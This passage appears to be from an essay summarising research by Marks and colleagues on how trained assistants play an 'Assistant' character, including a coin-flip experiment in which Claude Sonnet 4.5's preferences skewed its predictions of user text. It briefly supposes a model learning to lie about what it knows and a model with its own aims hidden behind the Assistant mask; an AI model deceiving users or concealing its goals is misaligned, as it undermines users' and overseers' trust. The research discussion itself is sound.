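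On this account, a request for the 2031 report produces a story within a story. The model writes the Assistant, and the Assistant writes the institute's researchers. Those researchers can know only what the model predicts the Assistant could come up with. To get past this limit, the model would have to write the researchers directly, as a base model does when it continues an ordinary document.

Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a switch. A model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to write as a dishonest Alice, or it might answer those questions as Bob, who truthfully doesn't know. A user who wants text from another world needs the model to switch writers, as in the second case. But the model can write as Bob because its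 training data includes what people wrote in 2020, and that data includes nothing by anyone who lived through prompt B's ban.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model could have its own aims, with the Assistant only a mask. At the other, it could be a neutral simulator, with all the purposeful behavior belonging to the characters. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, or the model might be telling a story whose plot leads to outcomes the Assistant never intended.

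One experiment gives evidence against the view that a trained assistant is still a pure predictor, because the Assistant's preferences affected the model's prediction of what a user would write. In the prompt, a user offers two tasks, a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and flips a coin to choose between them. The text breaks off just as the user is about to announce the result, so the model has to predict what the user types next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads", which leads to the harmless task, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many pairs of tasks, while the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result about half the probability.

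If preferences can spill over like this, the Assistant's character may still shape the report when a user gives prompt A to a trained assistant as plain text, without chat formatting. A base model avoids that particular problem, but the leading companies mostly sell access to assistants.

The results may also change as companies do more of the later training. Marks and colleagues say their account did not become noticeably less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think a decline is plausible. If that happens, understanding the Assistant well would not be enough to predict what the model will do with prompt A.
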